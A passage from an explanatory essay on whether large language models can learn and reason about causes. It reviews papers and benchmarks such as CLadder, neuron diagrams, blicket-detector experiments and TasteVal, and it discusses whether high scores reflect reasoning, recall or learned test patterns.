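Direct rebuttals of the paper are hard to find, but some arguments apply to it. *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a powerful enough learner could learn causality from an abstract description of it. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) offer evidence for something like this in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They found that systems that had only observed experts' experiments during training could learn strategies for experimenting and use them once allowed to act, particularly when the training data included explanations. They still expect systems that act during training to do better, and Lampinen told the 2024 workshop that the LLMs of the time probably didn't meet the necessary conditions.

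*LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) defends the stronger claim. It argues that LLMs have no theoretical basis for identifying causes, because they predict words in the order of the text, not of cause and effect. It says that word order, irrelevant detail and the distance between two terms can distort an LLM's causal judgements. These are good reasons to distrust an LLM's answer, but they don't show that it has no causal model. People who read "the ground is wet because it rained" can tell that the rain came first, even though the sentence mentions it second.

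Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, try to prove a limit. They consider two causal graphs that give rise to nearly the same observations, and show that a model's score for the right one can exceed its score for the wrong one by only so much:

score(right) − score(wrong) ≤ Bκ√(2δ)

B limits the size of the learned weights, and κ limits the size of the features the model uses to describe its input. δ measures how much the two candidates differ in those features. As the number of variables grows, the descriptions of two similar graphs overlap more, so δ shrinks towards zero, which makes the difference in scores shrink too.

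The proof assumes "lazy" training, in which a network's features stay almost fixed while it learns. That is a doubtful description of how an LLM learns from vast amounts of text. The main illustration is also poor. It compares the chain V1 → V2 → V3 with the fork V1 ← V2 → V3, but these graphs imply exactly the same independences, so no learner could tell them apart from those alone. The proposed remedy is to ask the LLM simple questions about interventions and let a separate program weigh the candidate graphs. This is guaranteed to work only if the LLM answers such rung-two questions correctly more often than not, which is a strange assumption about a system that supposedly can't be causal.

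By 2025 Willig, one of the parrot paper's lead authors, had softened his position. He asked in a lecture whether LLMs could get beyond the first rung without interacting with the world during training, and answered that "they can free themselves through deliberate reasoning", citing Lampinen's experiments.

Willig now looks for understanding in the ability to tell when a causal relation holds and when it changes. He gives the example of a judge who notices that fatigue biases decisions only under certain conditions, such as when the cases are complex. He and his colleagues have developed "meta-causal models" to describe how arrows in a causal graph appear, vanish or change their character. These differ from the meta SCMs of 2023, which describe how text can carry causal facts. An ordinary SCM with a fixed graph wouldn't meet Willig's new standard for understanding either, and he asks on one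 of his slides whether an SCM "knows" that it is causal.

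## Tests of whether language models recite, reason or discover causes

An LLM can reach a correct causal answer by recalling it, by working it out from facts in the question, or by running experiments. Tests differ in which of these they allow.

### Naming the cause in a well-known pair

Recall is hardest to rule out when the questions are about familiar things. The Tübingen pairs (Mooij and colleagues, 2016) are 108 sets of measurements of two variables, such as the altitude and temperature of various places. Researchers use them to test programs that infer from the measurements which variable causes the other. Kıcıman and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, gave LLMs only the names of the variables. The best result was about 97% correct.

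Zečević and colleagues object that this score doesn't show causal understanding, because the LLMs never used the measurements and could answer from the names of everyday concepts. They add that the people who compiled the pairs don't guarantee that every label is right. One pair they consider doubtful is the week of measurement (1 to 14) and the protein content of a cow's milk that week.

Because the measurements went unused, recall could explain the whole score. The complaint about labels is weaker, because wrong labels would normally lower the score of a model that knew the right answers. The milk question is also easier than it looks, since protein in milk can't change what week it is.

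The objection does not rule out the main use that Kıcıman and colleagues propose for LLMs, which is to stand in for human experts when researchers set up a causal analysis. For that, an LLM only has to reproduce what experts know. To test Pearl's claim, researchers would have to give the LLM the columns of numbers without their names.

### Reasoning from stated premises

CLadder, which Jin and colleagues released in 2023, gives the LLM all the information it needs in each question. A program selects a causal graph and some probabilities, calculates the answer using Pearl's rules, and writes the problem in English. The set has 10,112 yes-or-no questions, with 3,160 on each of the first two rungs of Pearl's ladder of causation and 3,792 on the third, counterfactuals.

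Vamosi and Forkert (2025) give an example in *CRAwDAD*. Talent and hard work both directly affect whether an elite institution admits a student, and the correlation between them among admitted students is −0.66. The question is whether talent affects hard work among those students.

The answer is no, because the graph has arrows from talent and effort to admission but none between the two. The correlation comes from looking only at students who got in. Suppose half of applicants are talented, half work hard, the two traits are independent, and the institution admits anyone who has at least one of them. Then all of the untalented students who get in work hard, but only half of the talented ones do, which gives a correlation of −0.5 among admitted students.

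Vamosi and Forkert had two LLMs debate this question. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 answered yes at first, because the correlation was large. Qwen3 pointed out that selection had produced the correlation, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer.

An LLM could still get many such questions right by ignoring the premises and recalling how the world works. CLadder therefore includes versions with strange premises, such as "ear shape affects lung tar deposits", and versions with invented words, such as "zory affects gwet". Strange premises mislead a model that relies on recall, and invented words leave it with nothing to recall. If an LLM does equally well on all versions, it isn't getting its answers from remembered facts about tar or vaccination.

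Scores have risen quickly. In the original study, GPT-4 got 70.4% with a prompt that spelled out the steps of causal inference, and 62.1% on counterfactuals. Vamosi and Forkert found that Qwen3, a model small enough to run themselves, got 84.2% without debate. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.7% for GPT-5.5 when it reasons before answering.

GPT-5.5 also did almost equally well whatever the names. It scored 94.2% and 94.5% on two sets of ordinary stories, 94.1% on the set with invented words and 95.2% on the counterintuitive set. This is evidence against Pearl's claim that an LLM can't apply the structure of the firing squad to a story about inoculations. But every CLadder question includes the whole structure, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an LLM can learn a structure from one story and recognise it unprompted in another.

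### Has GPT-5.5 learned causal reasoning, or has it learned CLadder?

CLadder questions keep the same form when their nouns are changed. Clarke and colleagues argue that recent LLMs have probably been trained on these questions and learned patterns that reveal the answers. Copies of the questions are widespread online, and the paper cites another team's observation that OpenAI's o4-mini produced CLadder-style text without being asked to.

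The test certainly contains these patterns. Many questions about the average effect of an intervention give the probability of the outcome with and without the treatment, so deciding whether the treatment makes the outcome more likely only requires comparing the two numbers. Even when a question gives seven probabilities, the first two are nearly always enough to answer it. A model limited to rung one could therefore pass much of this rung-two test. Questions in which observation and intervention point in opposite directions, like the drug example of Bareinboim and colleagues, would be much more informative.

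The talent question belongs to a type with an even simpler pattern. The answer to "does X affect Y?" is always no, and the answer to "does X not affect Y?" is always yes. The program that writes CLadder includes a correlation in these questions but never uses it to determine the answer.

To test how well such patterns predict the answers, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple program that combines the votes of many decision trees. Its only inputs were superficial features, such as the length of the question, a few of its probabilities, and whether it contained words like "increase". The forest got 86.8% of questions right. The LLMs in this comparison reasoned before answering.

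| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of an intervention | 96.8% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Effect on those who had the treatment | 99.0% | 88.6% | 88.3% |
| Selection, as in the talent question | 100% | 94.5% | 69.7% |
| Counterfactuals with no element of chance | 48.6% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| All ten types | 86.8% | 94.7% | 93.5% |

These results fit the paper's explanation less well than the overall scores suggest. If GPT-5.6 Sol had learned CLadder's patterns, it should have learned the easiest one, which is in the selection questions, but it got almost a third of those questions wrong. On deterministic counterfactuals, the forest did no better than guessing, while both LLMs got over 93% right. The firing squad puzzle is of this type. The forest's shortcuts can't explain the LLMs' success on these questions, though the LLMs may have found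 some other shortcut.

Clarke and colleagues also deleted parts of the questions. Without the causal graph, the accuracy of five leading LLMs fell by at most 4.2 percentage points. The LLMs may have been taking shortcuts, but the questions had ordinary names, so an LLM could often guess the missing graph from what it knew about the world. Deleting the graph from questions with made-up names, such as zory and gwet, would have been a better test. When the researchers deleted probabilities that the calculation requires, the LLMs still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. That result is harder to explain without shortcuts, although some questions, like the one about talent, need no numbers.

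In the researchers' most striking evidence of brittleness, GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly every time, but got it wrong almost every time after they removed "hard" from "hard-working". It answered a nearly identical question correctly in only 8% of attempts. Such a small change in wording wouldn't affect someone who had worked out the answer from the graph and the numbers.

The researchers then tried CounterBench, a newer set of counterfactual questions with abstract variable names. All the commercial LLMs scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, where guessing gives 50%. If these scores reflect the models' ability, success on CLadder doesn't carry over to similar problems. But GPT-3.5 scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out years later, so the short prompt or the wording of the questions may explain the low scores. The random forest got 79.1%, so CounterBench also has superficial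 patterns, which the LLMs apparently didn't exploit.

CLadder rules out recall of causal facts as the explanation for recent scores, but it can't show how much those scores reflect reasoning and how much familiarity with the test.

### Neuron diagrams

Philosophers use neuron diagrams to test definitions of "cause". Each circle stands for a neuron that fires or doesn't, and lines show which neurons stimulate or inhibit others. In *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models*, Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025) turned 25 of these diagrams into text and asked LLMs what caused the last neuron to fire or not fire.

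In one famous diagram, neuron C fires and makes D fire, and D makes E fire. Neuron A also fires and would have made E fire through neuron B, but C stops B from firing.

C → D → E
A → B → E, with B blocked by C

Most people judge that C, not A, caused E to fire. But if C hadn't fired, B would have, and E would have fired anyway. The simple rule that a cause is something without which the effect wouldn't have happened therefore wrongly implies that C didn't cause E to fire. An LLM has to follow both what happened and what would have happened otherwise.

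GPT-4 correctly named C and D as the causes, but it said that A had prevented B from firing, when in fact C had. Vervoort and Nikolaev marked the answer correct because they were grading the causes and not the explanation.

GPT-4 got 13 of the 25 diagrams right, and GPT-3.5 got one. In a later round, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking got 14 fully right, DeepSeek-R1 got 10 and o3-mini got 2. These later scores aren't comparable with GPT-4's because the researchers changed the instructions to ask only for the earliest causes and for short answers without the reasoning steps. All these models are now old.

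GPT-4 may have recalled some of its correct answers, because many of the diagrams come from a 2013 book by the philosophers L. A. Paul and Ned Hall. The paper details GPT-4's answers to eight of the book's diagrams, and six are correct. GPT-4 did much worse on four diagrams with features that don't appear in the book's classic examples, such as crossing paths. Those diagrams were also more complicated, so the worse results could be due to unfamiliarity, difficulty or both. Testing GPT-4 on new diagrams of the same size as the published ones would separate the two explanations.

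Philosophers have no agreed definition of "cause" that covers all such diagrams, so Vervoort and Nikolaev had to write their own to grade the answers. For diagrams that aren't in the book, they relied on their intuitions. Some of the answers they marked wrong may therefore reflect a different definition of "cause" rather than a mistake by the LLM.

### Learning to experiment

In all the tests so far, someone else supplied the causal structure, whereas Pearl's raw-data test requires the system to find it. Every LLM in the experiments below was trained on human text about experiments, so success can't show that it would succeed without that text.

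Some of the learners in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* had not been trained on text. Lampinen and colleagues trained a small neural network to imitate a programmed expert. Each problem had a new causal graph with five variables, A to E. The expert set each variable in turn, observed the effect on the others, and then chose the best intervention for raising a particular variable.

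In the training examples, D never affected E, even indirectly. The researchers then gave the network new problems in which D was on the strongest causal path to E, and let it run its own experiments. The network found the new connection, which it couldn't have recalled from training, and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched strategies based on correlations.

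This meets much of the raw-data test, since the network got numbers rather than articles and ran its own experiments. But it learned its method by copying an expert that could already find causes, and the test problems were small and tidy, like the training problems.

The same paper tested Chinchilla, a DeepMind LLM trained only to predict text. Objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and one of these features secretly determined which object earned a reward. The LLM saw four worked examples in which that feature was always one of the same two. It then had to experiment to find that the third feature now determined the reward. It succeeded only when the examples included explanations or reasoning.

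Chinchilla had to go beyond the answers in its examples, which a pure parrot couldn't do, but it had only three features to choose from, so the discovery is modest. Lampinen and colleagues argue more broadly that the results of an experiment are still experimental evidence when you read about them instead of doing the experiment. Contrary to the parrot hypothesis, they hold that an LLM can learn from such text how to investigate something new.

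### The blicket detector

Developmental psychologists study how children learn causes with a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up or plays music when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. The child has to work out which objects are blickets. Under an "or" rule, any blicket turns the machine on, while under an "and" rule all the blickets must be on it together. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which LLMs reliably worked out "or" rules but failed on "and" rules, as adults also tend to.

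In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) let adults and six LLMs choose their own tests. The learner had to identify which of four objects were "nexioms" and which of two rules applied. Any set of the objects could be nexioms under either rule, so there were 32 possibilities. The researchers used that name so that neither the adults nor the LLMs would connect the task with the published experiments.

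GPT-5 solved 22 of 24 "and" problems and all 24 "or" problems. Of the 51 adults who did each kind, 34 solved the "and" problem and 48 the "or" problem, so GPT-5 beat the average adult on both. The other LLMs did much worse than GPT-5 on "and" problems. GPT-5-mini solved 15 of 24, DeepSeek's reasoning model solved 8, and its ordinary chat model solved 1.

Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong LLMs fell short of the top human performers on "and" rules, but they defined top performers as people who got everything right, so no LLM could have scored higher. The number of tests is a fairer comparison. On the "and" problems they solved, GPT-5 averaged 10.4 tests, all successful adults averaged 11.2, and the top group averaged 8.5.

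All of them could have used fewer tests. Suppose objects 1 and 2 are the nexioms and the rule is "and". One could test three objects at a time, leaving out a different one each time. The machine stays off when 1 or 2 is left out, and turns on when 3 or 4 is left out. The two tests where it stays off include all four objects between them, so no object can turn it on alone. Since it does turn on in the other two tests, the rule must be "and", and the objects it needs are 1 and 2. These four tests eliminate 31 of the 32 possibilities.

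Repeatedly looking for cases that fit a first guess wastes tests. In a separate blicket experiment, *Failing to Falsify* (2026) found that LLMs with less of this confirmation bias solved the problem more often.

The nexiom task comes closer to Pearl's test than any question about smoking could. The LLM can't have read which objects are nexioms, so it has to find out by acting, much as Pearl's baby in the crib does. But it may have learned the method from text, since psychologists have written about blickets for over 25 years and the new name only partly disguises the task. The machine is also far simpler than a hospital's records, because it always follows its rule and no hidden factor affects both the objects and the result.

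### Research with real experiments

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested LLMs on eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each LLM chose experiments and drew conclusions from the results. The same separate coding agent ran the experiments for every LLM, so that programming skill would not affect the comparison. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours in all.

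The researchers recruited 24 human experts, with at least two on each problem, and compared each LLM with the best human attempt. An LLM counts as twice as efficient if it reaches the same score with half as much computing for its experiments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human attempt.

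This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of the final results has doubled about every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration.

Opus 5.5 probably didn't recall published answers, because the problems were new and the researchers haven't released them. It also had to learn from experimental results that nobody had interpreted for it, which is a large part of what Pearl asks of an automated scientist. But LLMs are trained on a great deal of writing about AI research, and they could use it to judge which experiments are worth trying, as human experts use what they have read. TasteVal also scores a researcher's results, not the causal explanation behind them, so an LLM could score well by finding a change that improves a system even if it is wrong about why the change works.
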